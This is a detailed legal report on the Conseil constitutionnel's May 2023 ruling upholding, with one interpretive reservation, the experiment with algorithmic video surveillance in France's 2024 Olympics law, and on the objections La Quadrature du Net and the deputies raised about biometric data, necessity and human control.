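# The Conseil constitutionnel's May 2023 ruling on AI cameras in the French Olympics law, and La Quadrature du Net's response

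## The Olympics law and its camera experiment, December 2022 to April 2023

On 17 May 2023 the Conseil constitutionnel, which rules on whether French laws comply with the Constitution, upheld article 10 of the law on the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games, subject to one condition (*Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023*). The article let police and transport operators test algorithmic video surveillance, which is software that analyses camera images and alerts an operator when it detects a chosen kind of event. Opponents dispute the ruling for two main reasons. Article 10 forbids the use of biometric data, but they argue that software cannot detect behaviour without it. They also expected the experiment to continue after the Games.

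### How the software works

An ordinary surveillance camera sends images to a control room, where agents watch them on screens. Algorithmic video surveillance puts a program between the camera and the agent. Each image reaches the program as a grid of coloured pixels, more than two million of them in high definition, and a statistical model reduces the grid to a simpler description, such as the presence of a person or a suitcase. To train the model, developers gather many images, people label them by hand (suitcase or no suitcase), and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model until its errors on these examples fall to an acceptable level. For video, further models track each object from one image to the next. Technopolice's *Projet de loi relatif aux Jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2023), a dossier that the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net wrote for members of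 parliament, describes these steps in detail.

The model raises an alarm only if someone has attached a detection rule to it. The Paris transport operator RATP, for example, tested a system at the Les Halles station that picked out people who stayed still for more than 300 seconds. The model detected the people, and the rule set the time limit. When a rule's condition is met, the software notifies an operator, who looks at the images and decides what to do. The same model can be used with many rules. As Technopolice pointed out, software that finds a person standing still on the roadway will also find one standing still on the pavement, where the police may be looking for beggars.

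*Rapport sur le projet de loi relatif aux jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques*, by the Senate's rapporteur on the bill, Canayer (2023), sorted such systems on a four-level scale taken from an earlier Senate inquiry. First-level software detects only that something is present or has changed. Second-level software recognises categories, such as pedestrians, vehicle types, intrusions or "suspicious" behaviour. Third-level software follows one individual through a crowd, by clothing for instance, without identifying them; the national railway SNCF had experimented with this. The fourth level is biometric recognition, by face, iris, gait or voice. European data protection law defines biometric data as data that concern a person's physical, physiological or behavioural features and allow or confirm unique identification. On Canayer's scale, event detection belongs to the second level and is not biometric,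 a classification that La Quadrature du Net rejected.

### Article 10, clause by clause

Documents from before the final vote call the provision article 7, its number in the bill. Article 7 of the finished law was a different provision, in the chapter on doping, and the Conseil struck it down. The text below is the version promulgated in *Loi no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023 relative aux jeux Olympiques* (2023).

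Paragraph I allows software to analyse images from fixed surveillance cameras and from cameras on aircraft, which in practice means drones. The software may be used only to secure sporting, recreational or cultural events that are particularly exposed, because of the size of the crowd or the circumstances, to a risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. Concerts and festivals can qualify as well as the Olympics. The cameras may be at and around the venue, in public transport vehicles and stations, and on the roads that serve them. The software analyses the images in real time to detect "predetermined events" that may present or reveal those risks. Its alerts may go to the national police and gendarmerie, fire and rescue services, municipal police, and the internal security services of SNCF and RATP.

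Paragraph IV bars the software from using biometric identification systems, processing biometric data, applying facial recognition, or automatically linking its results with other files of personal data. The software may only produce an alert naming the event. No decision about an individual and no prosecution may rest on that alert alone, and the system's operators must keep control of it at all times.

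Paragraph V of the article leaves the list of events to a decree, which the Government issues after taking the advice of the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The decree, which came in August 2023, also fixes which services may use the software and how their agents qualify and train. An assessment of expected benefits and risks must accompany it. The CNIL's advice does not bind the Government. *Amendement no CL364*, by three ecologist deputies, Regol, Iordanoff and Lucas (2023), would have made it binding, but the Assembly's law committee rejected the change.

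Under paragraph VI, the State may develop the software itself, commission it from a third party or buy it. In each case, the training data must be relevant, adequate and representative, the system must log its alerts, operators must be able to interrupt it, and the software must go through a test phase before use. An administrative authority certifies that the software meets these requirements and publishes the certificate.

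Each deployment then needs a separate authorisation from the prefect, the State's representative in the department, or in Paris from the prefect of police. The prefect may grant it only if the use is proportionate, and must publish a reasoned decision that names the event, the area and the duration. An authorisation lasts at most a month and is renewable. The prefect receives a weekly account of the system's use and "may" suspend or end the authorisation once the conditions for it no longer hold. The Conseil attached its condition to the word "may".

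The public must receive notice in advance, unless circumstances prevent it or notice would defeat the purpose. Paragraph IX lets the State use a sample of camera images as training data for as long as strictly necessary, up to twelve months from the recording. The images must be destroyed when the experiment ends. The Senate's law committee had wanted a stricter rule. According to Canayer, it allowed such reuse only until the images' normal retention period ended.

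The law ends the experiment on 31 March 2025 and requires the Government to give Parliament an evaluation by 31 December 2024. Accounts of the bill give different end dates because the date changed several times. The Conseil d’État's *Avis sur un projet de loi relatif aux jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2022) proposed postponing the end to June 2025 to allow time to learn from the Games. When the bill reached the Senate, the end date was 30 June 2025. The Assembly's law committee brought it forward to 31 December 2024, the date speakers used in the March debate, and Parliament then settled on 31 March 2025.

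### From the bill to the final vote

Some French towns were already using software of this kind without a law that dealt with it. Some argued that none was needed as long as the software served the same purposes as the cameras and used no biometric data, but by 2022 that position had become hard to maintain. Canayer reports that the Conseil d'État, which advises the Government on bills and is also the highest administrative court, had apparently concluded in an unpublished opinion of October 2021 that any use of artificial intelligence on images of public space required an explicit statute. Its apparent reason was that artificial intelligence changes the scale on which the authorities can exploit those images. The CNIL came to a similar view in July 2022 about the most intrusive systems. The Government therefore had to ask Parliament for a law if it wanted to use the software for the Olympics.

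Its case rested on the scale of the event. Canayer gives 13.5 million expected spectators, an opening ceremony along six kilometres of the Seine in front of up to 600,000 people, and a daily need for 45,000 public agents and 22,000 to 33,000 private guards, when private security firms were struggling to recruit. Cameras could extend what officers on the ground see, but they would produce more images than people can watch. The software would pick out a weapon or an abandoned parcel, a person in a closed area, or a crowd growing too dense or moving against the flow, and an agent would then decide whether to send officers, call for help or open an exit. Loukili (2024), in *La sécurité et l’intelligence artificielle*, mentions another motive, which was to avoid a repeat of the disorder at the Champions League final at the Stade de France. The earlier Senate inquiry recorded that the police also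 wanted to go beyond crowd management and spot people who cover their faces, so that officers could follow those they regarded as potential threats.

The CNIL gave its opinion on the draft bill on 8 December 2022, and the Conseil d'État gave its own a week later. Both observed that the text set close limits on the experiment. The Conseil d'État acknowledged that the measure could affect privacy, freedom of movement and the freedoms of opinion and demonstration. It asked for a principle of human control and for quality requirements on training data, and then found no constitutional objection. The CNIL welcomed the changes the Government had made at its request but, according to Vie publique's *Sécurité des JO 2024 de Paris* (2023), kept reservations about some of the bill's measures.

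The Government tabled the bill in the Senate on 22 December 2022, under the accelerated procedure. In January the Senate's law committee replaced the words "artificial intelligence", which French law did not define, with "algorithmic processing". It also added the proportionality test, the weekly reports to the prefect, a general power of control for the CNIL and a place for members of parliament in the evaluation. The Senate adopted the bill at the end of the month.

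The Assembly opened its plenary debate on the evening of 20 March 2023, straight after voting on two motions of censure over the pension reform. Le Priol (2023), in *JO 2024 : l’intelligence artificielle rendra-t-elle la vidéosurveillance plus efficace ?*, called article 7 the most controversial part of the bill. Two days later, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral, 2e séance du mercredi 22 mars 2023* (2023), deputies defended twelve amendments to delete it. Most came from the left, though not all. Xavier Breton, a conservative who supported stronger security for the Games, objected that nobody had publicly evaluated the surveillance cameras France already had. Nicolas Dupont-Aignan, who had installed many cameras as a mayor, refused to sign a "blank cheque". Stéphane Peu, a communist, wanted to vote for the bill but objected to article 7 because deputies had no documentation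 to help them judge whether the software was useful. Jean-Claude Raux, an ecologist, asked how a program would tell the mosh pit at a metal festival from a dangerous crowd movement. The bill left that question to the decree and the test phase.

Opposition outside Parliament was international. In ARTICLE 19's *Civil society public letter on the proposed French law*, 38 organisations, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and two associations of football supporters, urged deputies to reject the article. They wrote that France would become the first member state of the European Union to explicitly legalise such surveillance. They feared for people who spend much of their time in the street, because a system might class begging or a stationary gathering as atypical. The bill neither named nor excluded such events, and suppliers were advertising functions to detect them. Human Rights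 Watch's *French MPs Approve Controversial Surveillance Tech Under Olympics Pretext* also cites warnings from France's national consultative commission on human rights and from 49 members of the European Parliament.

The Assembly kept the article and adopted the bill on 28 March. A joint committee of the two houses agreed on a common text on 4 April. The Assembly passed that text on 11 April by 244 votes to 57, with 21 abstentions, according to Datan's *Législature 16* (2023). Just over half of the 577 deputies took part. The Senate gave final approval the next day.

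### La Quadrature du Net and Technopolice

La Quadrature du Net defends digital freedoms. Since 2019, its Technopolice campaign had been documenting police surveillance technology in French public spaces, largely by requesting administrative documents. Algorithmic video surveillance soon became its main subject. Many requests went unanswered. Dijon had not replied after more than two years, and Marseille withheld documents even though the commission on access to administrative documents had sided with the campaign.

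The Technopolice campaign found from contracts, product manuals and court proceedings that the technology was already in use. It counted at least 35 towns that reportedly had software from BriefCam, with facial recognition as an option. In Suresnes, a suburb of Paris, the company XXII had trained its algorithms on the town's own cameras. Marseille had begun its trial before completing the impact assessment that data protection law requires. The CNIL asked for additions, but as far as the campaign could establish, the city never finished the document. In September 2022 La Quadrature du Net submitted a collective complaint with more than 15,000 signatures to the CNIL.

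The dossier of 21 January 2023 drew on this record to ask members of parliament to reject article 7 outright. It predicted that the experiment would become permanent, citing the algorithms that French intelligence services use to scan communications data and the state of emergency measures, both of which began as temporary. It also questioned whether the safeguards could work. A log shows which alerts a system raised, but not why a deep neural network raised them. A duty to prevent bias assumes that engineers can control which features a model picks up, and often they cannot. These technical objections have force against the wording of paragraph VI but apply less to safeguards that do not depend on understanding the model, such as the one-month limit or the prefect's duty to give reasons. The dossier also argued that the software necessarily processes biometric data, an argument La Quadrature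 du Net would soon put to the Conseil.

### How the Conseil reviews a law

A French law takes effect only after the President of the Republic promulgates it. Between the final vote and promulgation, the President, the Prime Minister, the president of either house, sixty deputies or sixty senators can refer the law to the Conseil under article 61 of the Constitution. Associations and citizens have no such right. The Conseil then has one month to rule, or eight days if the Government declares the matter urgent, and the President cannot promulgate the law in the meantime. More than sixty deputies from La France insoumise and the ecologists referred the Olympics law on 17 April 2023, and the Conseil took the full month to rule.

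The deputies state their complaints and the Government answers them in writing. People and groups who are not parties to the case can also send written arguments, called external contributions. La Quadrature du Net (2023) sent one together with a lawyers' union, a magistrates' union, the research association CREIS-Terminal and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Conseil may take these contributions into account but does not have to reply to them, so its silence on a point raised only in a contribution is not a rejection of that point.

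The Conseil can find a provision constitutional, or strike down all or part of it. It can also issue a reservation of interpretation, which declares the provision constitutional only if it is read in the way the Conseil states. Authorities and courts must then follow that reading. The Conseil strikes down legislative riders, which are amendments without even an indirect link to the original bill, whatever their content. It reviews only the text Parliament finally adopted. The deputies had also challenged an article 8 bis that the Assembly passed at first reading, but the Conseil dismissed that complaint because the article was no longer in the final text.

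Under article 61, the Conseil constitutionnel reviews whether a law complies with the Constitution, not whether it complies with treaties. It repeated this in the same decision when it declined to consider a complaint that Parliament had ignored European rules on artificial intelligence, which were still in draft. The ordinary and administrative courts test French measures against European Union law in later cases. This put opponents of article 10 at a disadvantage, because the definition of biometric data they relied on comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Before the Conseil, they had to recast their dispute over that definition as a complaint about privacy and other constitutional rights.

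## The arguments put to the Conseil, April and May 2023

In the deputies' referral of 17 April 2023, *Recours au Conseil constitutionnel*, Panot and Chatelain (2023), leaders of the La France insoumise and ecologist groups, challenged article 10 and other parts of the Olympics law. The Conseil constitutionnel received six external contributions between that day and 2 May, according to its *Liste des contributions extérieures* (2023). The French Government responded on 10 May in its *Observations du Gouvernement sur la loi relative aux jeux olympiques et paralympiques* (2023). It answered the deputies but not the outside contributors, and so left some of La Quadrature du Net's arguments unanswered.

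### The deputies' grounds

Panot and Chatelain saw no reason for the experiment to run until 31 March 2025 when the Paralympic Games would end on 8 September 2024. They relied on a 1993 decision in which the Conseil required Parliament to define precisely an experiment's nature, scope and evaluation, and they quoted the national bar council, which had called this experiment "supposedly experimental". The Government replied that the Conseil checks only whether Parliament has itself set an end date. It argued that 22 months was not excessive, since the decree and the software had to come first. It added that article 10 was never confined to the Games, and that the software might be used at open-air concerts or Christmas markets after September 2024. This settles the argument about dates, but it also confirms the deputies' worry that a law about the Olympics had set up a trial of much wider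 use.

The deputies also argued that nobody had shown a need for the experiment. They compared article 10 with a law on police drones that the Conseil had upheld in January 2022 because it listed the permitted purposes. They said article 10 referred only to broad and hypothetical risks. The comparison does not help them much, because the drone purposes they quoted included protecting property, regulating traffic and watching borders, whereas article 10 covers only terrorism and serious harm to people.

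On privacy, they started from the Conseil's 1995 decision on surveillance cameras, which required safeguards for individual freedoms. They argued that software that analyses the images calls for stronger safeguards, and quoted the CNIL's view that such software changes the nature of video systems. They gave the example of a parent who walks against the flow of a crowd to look for a child. The software flags the parent, and a police check may follow. They also named freedom of movement, opinion and protest as rights at stake, but said little about how article 10 would restrict them. The Government replied, in one sentence each, that the article did not restrict movement at all and that it did not affect the right to demonstrate. The Government did not consider whether people might avoid a place because software was analysing what they did there.

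The equality argument was more specific. In 2021 the Conseil had allowed municipal police to search people at the entrance to events, provided the criteria for choosing whom to search excluded all discrimination. Panot and Chatelain claimed that article 10 contained no such rule, and that a model might learn to associate a risk with certain clothes or a skin colour. They overstated the gap because, as the Government pointed out, paragraph VI requires objective criteria and measures to identify and prevent bias. The Government also argued, less convincingly, that software that does not identify people cannot distinguish between them by origin, sex or dress. But a detector can raise more false alarms about one group than another without identifying anyone.

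Finally, the deputies objected that Parliament had handed millions of images to a "non-human" authority, violating human dignity and the right to security against the State. They complained that Parliament had not formally adopted the principle of human primacy recommended by the Conseil d'État. That complaint is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV, which keeps the software under its operators' control at all times.

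### What a model learns

La Quadrature du Net's *Contribution extérieure* (2023), which the association and its four co-signatories sent on 19 April, began by explaining the technology. In simple cases a person can choose the features by which a program recognises an object. Behaviour on video involves too many variables for that, so developers use deep learning, in which successive layers of calculation derive the useful features from examples. La Quadrature du Net compared the process to a panel of knobs that the program turns by itself during training. The association had already warned in its January dossier that engineers often cannot control which features a model picks up. The contribution gave the example of a program that finds "suspicious" people more efficiently by looking for tracksuits, or for a skin colour, without the engineer knowing.

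La Quadrature du Net argued that images of people contain biometric information about their bodies, gait and movements, and that no one could prevent the model from using it. It also drew attention to what suppliers were selling. The company Evitech's list of "suspicious" behaviours included frequent stops, walking too slowly or too fast, a crouching silhouette, and the same silhouette appearing on several cameras in turn.

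The Government did not dispute this account of deep learning. The account shows that a model may use bodily features and that outsiders will struggle to find out whether it does, but not that every model must use them. Bodily features are of little use for detecting smoke or abandoned bags.

### Necessity

La Quadrature du Net drew five grounds of unconstitutionality from this premise. The first was that the State had not shown the software to be necessary. Under the 1995 decision, surveillance cameras must serve an aim of constitutional rank, and later decisions require measures that restrict freedom of expression to be necessary, suitable and proportionate. La Quadrature du Net wrote that neither the Government nor the rapporteurs had produced a study or technical document showing that the software could reveal a terrorist risk, and that no one had explained why the existing security measures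 at large events were not enough.

The Government nearly accepted the factual part of this argument. It "expected" the software to make prevention more effective, and said the experiment would confirm or refute this. It mentioned similar systems at Atocha station in Madrid and in Amsterdam, but gave no results from either. Its position has some logic, because a State that had to prove effectiveness in advance could never run an experiment. But the trial burdens the people being filmed whether or not the software works, and Parliament had no estimate of the likely benefit to weigh against that burden.

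### The essential content of rights

La Quadrature du Net next asked the Conseil to change its method. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the "essential content" of each right, and a court strikes down any measure that violates this core without weighing the measure's benefits or safeguards. La Quadrature du Net acknowledged that the Conseil does not apply EU law in this kind of review, but suggested that it derive the same test from the French Constitution. It cited the EU Court of Justice's 2015 *Schrems* judgment, which held that general access by public authorities to the content of electronic communications violates the core of the right to privacy.

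The association argued that people can escape behavioural analysis in public space only by staying out of public space, so the software denies the right instead of limiting it. It also relied on a 2019 decision in which the Conseil had recognised that general surveillance can deter people from expressing themselves. This was the most ambitious of the five grounds and probably the least likely to succeed. To accept it, the Conseil would have had to adopt a new constitutional test and then treat article 10 as permanent, general surveillance, although the article allows the software only around certain events, on authorisations of up to a month. La Quadrature du Net's description would fit a future in which the software runs everywhere better than it fits the text before the Conseil.

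### Disproportion

The third ground, manifest disproportion, took up the most space. Its main French authority was the Conseil's decision of 22 March 2012 on a database of identity documents. According to La Quadrature du Net's summary, the Conseil struck down the database because it covered much of the population, held biometric data, and could technically be searched for purposes other than those in the law. The Conseil judges whether such a system is proportionate by looking at the nature of the data, the scale of the processing, its technical characteristics and the conditions of access.

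The association applied these criteria to article 10. Large crowds would pass in front of the cameras. Developers could also train models on thousands of hours of images filmed in conditions "analogous" to those of the events. The people shown had not consented and could not effectively have their images erased. The State had authorised each camera for particular purposes, and would now use the images to produce new and more sensitive information. Unlike the 2012 law, however, article 10 creates no central register of identities that the police could search later.

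#### The German ruling

La Quadrature du Net cited a judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court of 16 February 2023, on automated data analysis by the police, to show that analysis matters even without new cameras. According to the group's summary, the court held that analysing data after they are collected interferes with people's rights again and needs its own justification, because it creates information about them that nobody could have drawn from the collection alone. The court objected that the law did not limit the type or amount of data, and did not distinguish people whom the police had reason to suspect from everyone else. It required a sufficiently concrete danger to particularly important interests.

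The Government took the opposite view of the French cameras. It wrote that Article 10 added no cameras and gave no new agents the right to watch the images, so any harm to privacy came "exclusively" from older laws. As a fallback, it argued that the police may legally watch all these images but in practice there are too many, and that the software makes it possible to look at images that would otherwise go unseen. If so, the software changes the position of the people filmed, which is the German court's point and undermines the Government's first argument.

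The two cases still differ considerably. The German software could build a profile of a person or group in one click, according to the seven international and foreign organisations that wrote to the Conseil on 24 April. Article 10 forbids automatic links with other files and allows only an alert that names the event. The German ruling is therefore good support for treating analysis as a separate interference, but weaker support for the claim that the interference under Article 10 was equally grave.

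#### "Unique identification"

The dispute over biometric data centred on the condition of "unique identification" in the definition given by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Panot and Chatelain left this condition out when they quoted the definition, which made it easy to conclude that detecting behaviour involves biometric data. La Quadrature du Net addressed the condition directly, citing guidelines on video devices from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. It interpreted them to mean that unique identification requires only the ability to tell that someone is one and the same person, even without a name. The association argued that software does this when it singles out a body in a crowd so that an officer can find and approach that person.

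In reply to the deputies' version of the argument, the Government said the software would report events and situations, not individuals. That is plainly right for some functions, since a report of smoke identifies nobody. Other functions are harder to classify. To detect that someone has stood still for 300 seconds, as in the RATP's test at Les Halles, software must establish that the same person appears in successive images. The Government did not plan to detect loitering, but it did plan to detect movement against a set direction, which also requires following someone, if only for a few seconds. Neither side discussed whether such brief tracking counts as unique identification.

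La Quadrature du Net called the ban on biometric data technically and legally false. If all event detection used biometric data, article 10 would forbid what it authorises, but software can detect smoke without such data. If only some software uses biometric data, the ban makes that software unlawful, and the CNIL and the administrative courts can enforce it. The ban would then fail only where the authorities misapplied it. A narrower objection still holds because the authority that certifies the software will have trouble checking compliance if developers cannot say which features their model relies on.

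#### The backpack

The parties also disagreed about what counts as a risk. During the Assembly debate of 22 March, the interior minister, Gérald Darmanin, said the software would pick out situations that may be harmless in themselves, such as someone putting a backpack on the ground, which could contain a bomb. La Quadrature du Net quoted this as an admission that the software would analyse everyone to find acts that are nearly always innocent. It argued that such acts fell far short of the concrete danger the German court had required.

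The Government saw this doubt as the reason to have a human operator. An alert has no effect until an agent looks at the images, and no decision about a person may be based on it alone. Both sides could therefore use the backpack example, because they disagreed about when the interference occurs. La Quadrature du Net counted the analysis of every passer-by as interference, while the Government counted only what an agent does after an alert. But the association weakened its case by describing an alert as information about a "presumption of guilt", since an alert may only name an event.

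### Rules left to the decree

The deputies and La Quadrature du Net both accused Parliament of negative incompetence, meaning that it had left to the executive what the Constitution reserves to the law. They objected that the decree would set both the list of events and the training of the agents who received the alerts. La Quadrature du Net cited a 2004 decision against a provision on files for preventing fraud. The Conseil had found that provision ambiguous about which offences counted as fraud, and had ruled that authorisations from the CNIL could not supply the missing detail.

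The parallel is close, because ministers and rapporteurs had repeatedly pointed to the CNIL when deputies asked about the events. Darmanin called it a counterweight that would prevent abuse. Sacha Houlié, who chaired the Assembly's law committee, told deputies that they might doubt the Government but could not doubt the CNIL. But the CNIL's opinion on the decree was only advisory. In its *Communiqué de l'Observatoire des libertés numériques (OLN)*, the Observatoire des libertés et du numérique, a coalition that includes La Quadrature du Net, wrote that the CNIL had failed on the subject and was no longer a counterweight at all.

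The Government maintained that Parliament had settled the essentials. The law covered only sporting, recreational and cultural events, which by definition left out political, trade union and religious gatherings, and a risk to property alone was not enough. Drawing up a list was a matter for a decree. It then told the Conseil what it planned to include:

- abandoned objects
- weapons that people carry visibly or use
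- people or vehicles going against a set direction
- people or vehicles entering a forbidden or sensitive area
- people on the ground
- crowd movements and dense concentrations of people
- fire and smoke

The Government also pointed out that in 2018 the Conseil d'État had declined to refer a similar complaint about a law on major events. But that law let the executive choose which gatherings were covered, not what a machine should look for in people's behaviour. The Government's list was narrower than Evitech's catalogue, which made the Government's plans look moderate. However, the list was also short enough to have been written into the law, and nothing in article 10 obliged this Government or a later one to keep to it.

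In their own contribution, the Socialist deputies accepted that Parliament could allow such an experiment, and asked only whether it had set specific enough limits. They wrote that Parliament could have listed the behaviours or fixed boundaries for the decree. The Assembly had rejected an amendment that would have ruled out discrimination prohibited by the criminal code.

### Private suppliers

The last of the five grounds concerned the companies that make the software. Article 12 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which has constitutional status, requires a public force that serves everyone. In its decision of 10 March 2011 on the internal security law known as LOPPSI, the Conseil inferred from Article 12 that the State may not delegate general surveillance of the streets to private persons. It therefore struck down provisions that would have let private operators run street cameras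 and watch the images for public authorities.

La Quadrature du Net argued that article 10 had a similar effect, because a private company would design the system that determines what looks abnormal and when to alert an operator, including to things the operator would have missed. It quoted the Assembly's rapporteur, Guillaume Vuilletet, as saying it was an illusion to think the State could do everything alone in a field where private firms were far ahead.

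The analogy is imperfect, because in 2011 private employees would have done the watching, whereas under article 10 the State chooses the events, and its agents or those of the transport operators receive the alerts. The association itself wrote that companies would hold these powers "indirectly". Still, it identified a real question about who decides in practice when a crowd is too dense or a person is moving the wrong way. The deputies had not raised this ground against article 10, and the Government did not discuss it in relation to that article.

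La Quadrature du Net also objected to article 16, on body scanners at venues, arguing that shorter queues did not justify them and that spectators would not feel free to refuse. It opposed the new stadium offences in article 17 because they could punish people who had caused no disturbance, including environmental protesters on a pitch.

### The international organisations and other contributors

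Seven organisations submitted the contribution of 24 April, including Privacy International, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Agora, a Russian association of human rights lawyers. To get around the Conseil's refusal to apply EU law, they argued that Article 10 itself refers to the GDPR, so the Conseil could not interpret the article without it. They quoted the definition of biometric data in full and argued that the alleged contradiction was itself a constitutional ground, because a law that lays down a rule and its opposite is not intelligible.

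The organisations also examined the term "serious" harm to people, which Article 10 uses but does not define. The part of the criminal code on offences against the person covers everything from mutilation to breach of professional secrecy. They compared this with *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), in which the European Court of Human Rights had criticised a surveillance law that covered even pickpocketing. Probably drawing on Agora's experience, they also warned that Russia had first used facial recognition at major sporting events during the 2018 World Cup, then extended it from region to region and used it against opponents.

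They made some of their arguments less carefully. They claimed that event detection works exactly like facial recognition, by comparing people with a stored template, but software can detect a person on the ground without anyone's template. They treated sorting people into categories as a form of biometric identification, although a category such as age or sex does not single anyone out. They also complained that the law set no maximum duration or area for drone use, although each authorisation of the software is limited in time and place.

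David Libeau, who wrote as an individual, offered more useful evidence on identification, citing research in which a few seconds of head and hand movements were enough to recognise users of virtual reality headsets. Headset sensors are far more precise than a street camera, but the result shows that behaviour alone can identify a person. Libeau also told the Conseil that ChatGPT had written most of his contribution, because he thought probably no one would read it. Philippe Latombe, a deputy who sat on the CNIL, was the only contributor to defend the experiment, which he called balanced and proportionate.

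### What the Government conceded

The Government defended the safeguards by stressing that anyone could challenge a prefect's authorisation before the administrative courts, including by an urgent application. It wrote that the word "may" in the prefect's power to suspend or end an authorisation obviously meant an obligation. The Conseil made that reading binding a week later. The Government also accepted that approval of the experiment would not decide whether a permanent system was constitutional. If Parliament later authorised general use of the software, the Conseil could examine its constitutionality again in light of the evaluation.

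## The decision of 17 May 2023

The Conseil constitutionnel dealt with article 10 in paragraphs 26 to 49 of its decision. It summarised the deputies' complaints, then set out the rules Parliament had to follow. Under article 37-1 of the Constitution, an experiment may depart from equality before the law for a limited purpose and time. Parliament must still define the experiment's purpose and conditions precisely enough and respect every other constitutional requirement. It must therefore balance privacy against the prevention of breaches of public order, as it would for a permanent law.

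### Analysis as a separate intrusion

Starting in paragraph 33, the Conseil held that Parliament may authorise software to analyse images from surveillance cameras and drones. Although the software does not change how the cameras collect images, its systematic, automated analysis can considerably increase the amount and precision of the information that the authorities extract. The Conseil therefore required "particular safeguards" for privacy.

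The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), an official explanation that does not bind the courts, describes the wording as new. It explains that analysing images can intrude further on privacy even when the police collected them lawfully. The Conseil rejected the Government's argument that any harm came exclusively from the older laws on cameras.

The commentary also cites the earlier rulings behind this standard. The 1995 ruling on surveillance cameras had required only "safeguards". In May 2021 the Conseil required "particular safeguards" for police drones, and struck down rules that let the police use them for any offence, however minor, with no limit on the area. In January 2022 it upheld a narrower version for the State's forces but rejected one for municipal police. The municipal version covered sporting, recreational and cultural events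 without restricting drones to those particularly exposed to serious disorder, and it gave the prefect no power to end an authorisation at any time. Article 10 includes both that restriction and that power, which suggests that its drafters worked from the 2022 ruling.

### Events, authorisations and the reservation

The Conseil found in one sentence that article 10 pursued a legitimate aim, preventing breaches of public order. It approved the choice of events in paragraph 37 because the law reserves the software for gatherings with particular risks of serious harm and excludes those where only property is at risk.

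Legal scholars were less satisfied with this limit. Bellivier and Guillard (2023), in *JOP 2024*, found the conditions for a prefect's authorisation strict but the limits on events, places and risks very loose. A prefect can nearly always cite the terrorist threat or a possible crowd movement, and nobody can precisely measure the danger of something that has not happened. Maxime de la Bruyère, in *La sécurité des Jeux*, observed that any crowd above a certain size is by definition at some physical risk. They are right that the wording rules out few large festivals or matches, but it does exclude political demonstrations and ordinary days in the street, where La Quadrature du Net most feared the software would eventually be used.

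In paragraph 38 the Conseil relied on the proportionality test, the prefect's duty to give reasons and access to the administrative courts. An urgent-applications judge there can suspend an authorisation or order any measure needed to protect a fundamental freedom, but this helps only if people learn of the authorisation in time. In a later amendment in the Assemblée nationale, La France insoumise deputies cited a December 2024 warning from the Defender of Rights, an independent authority, that people could not in practice bring urgent court challenges to these authorisations. The deputies wanted prefects to publish them at least a month before the software went into use.

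Under article 10, the prefect "may" end an authorisation whose conditions are no longer met. In paragraph 39, the Conseil ruled that this provision respects privacy only if "may" is read to mean that the prefect must end the authorisation immediately. This is the Conseil's only formal reservation on article 10.

Suppose a town holds a music festival from Friday to Sunday, and the prefect authorises the software until Monday morning to detect dangerous crowding. On Saturday night a storm wrecks the stage and the organisers cancel the last day, so the site is empty by Sunday noon. The literal text of article 10 would let the prefect leave the software running until Monday on the cameras around the site and at the tram stop. Under the reservation, the prefect must end the authorisation on Sunday, and a court can enforce that duty. The reservation changes nothing if the festival goes ahead as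 planned. It also does not ensure that the prefect hears of a cancellation, since the law requires only a weekly report, which may arrive after a three-day event is over.

The reservation required no concession from the Government, since it had already told the Conseil that "may" meant an obligation here. It also brought article 10 into line with the State drone rules upheld in January 2022, under which the prefect ends an authorisation as soon as its conditions are no longer met.

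The Conseil constitutionnel's *Communiqué de presse Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) mentions "several" reservations, but only one concerns article 10. The other concerns article 5, on genetic tests for doping. The authorities must inform athletes in such a way that, by choosing to compete, they also consent to genetic analysis of their samples.

Paragraph 40 adds the duty to inform the public. Bellivier and Guillard expected the authorities to rely often on the exceptions to advance notice. The Conseil mentioned these exceptions but did not limit them.

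### The instructions to the Government

In paragraph 41 the Conseil accepted that Parliament could leave the list of predetermined events to a decree, since the law itself named the risks that those events must present or reveal. It required the Government to ensure, under the supervision of the courts, that each event on the list can present or reveal such a risk at the gatherings where it occurs. The setting therefore matters, since a person walking against the flow may be a warning sign in a stadium tunnel but not in an open park.

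In paragraph 42, the Conseil recalled the ban on biometric techniques and data and gave the Government a second instruction, to make sure that the software can detect every listed event without using them.

Neither instruction is a reservation. The Conseil's commentary describes both as drawing the Government's attention to what it must do, and paragraphs 46 and 49 make the article's validity subject only to the reservation in paragraph 39. The wording alone would not show this, because the reservation on genetic tests uses almost the same words as paragraph 41, that it is "for" the authorities to ensure something under the supervision of the courts. The Conseil expressly called the genetic tests provision a reservation.

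In practice, the reservation and the instructions differ less than they appear to. The reservation requires everyone to read "may" in the law as "must". The instructions to the Government restate limits already in the law, and an administrative court can annul a decree that exceeds them. An opponent could therefore argue in court that a particular event reveals no serious risk, or that software cannot detect it without biometric data. De la Bruyère questioned whether excessive crowd density, which the Government later put on its list, reveals such a risk. At a gathering that draws millions of people, alerts about density might be of little use.

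The second instruction also allowed the Conseil to avoid the main technical dispute, which was whether detecting some events necessarily involves biometric data, as the deputies had argued. The Conseil neither accepted nor rebutted their argument. If they were right about an event, the Government could not list it.

This depends on what counts as biometric data. The Conseil repeated the usual definition, including the condition that the data "allow or confirm" unique identification, but did not interpret it. De la Bruyère set out two readings. On the first, which he attributed to Parliament and the Conseil, data are biometric only if the software processes them to identify someone. On the second, that of the civil liberties groups, data are biometric if they could identify someone.

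The Conseil never expressly adopted the first reading, but its reasoning depends on something close to it. Under the second reading, an ordinary image of a face would already be biometric, so the software could hardly analyse a crowd and the Conseil would have upheld a law that was almost impossible to use. The decision still does not settle whether briefly tracking a person without naming them counts as identification.

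### Alerts and human control

In paragraphs 43 to 45, the Conseil noted that an alert alone cannot justify a decision about anyone. While the software is in use, people must be able to check whether its criteria are objective and what kind of data it processes. It must also have human controls and a system to prevent and correct bias. The Conseil therefore concluded that Parliament had kept the software's development, use and any later changes under human control. This was its answer to the deputies who had complained of a "non-human" authority, and it is convincing as far as decisions are concerned.

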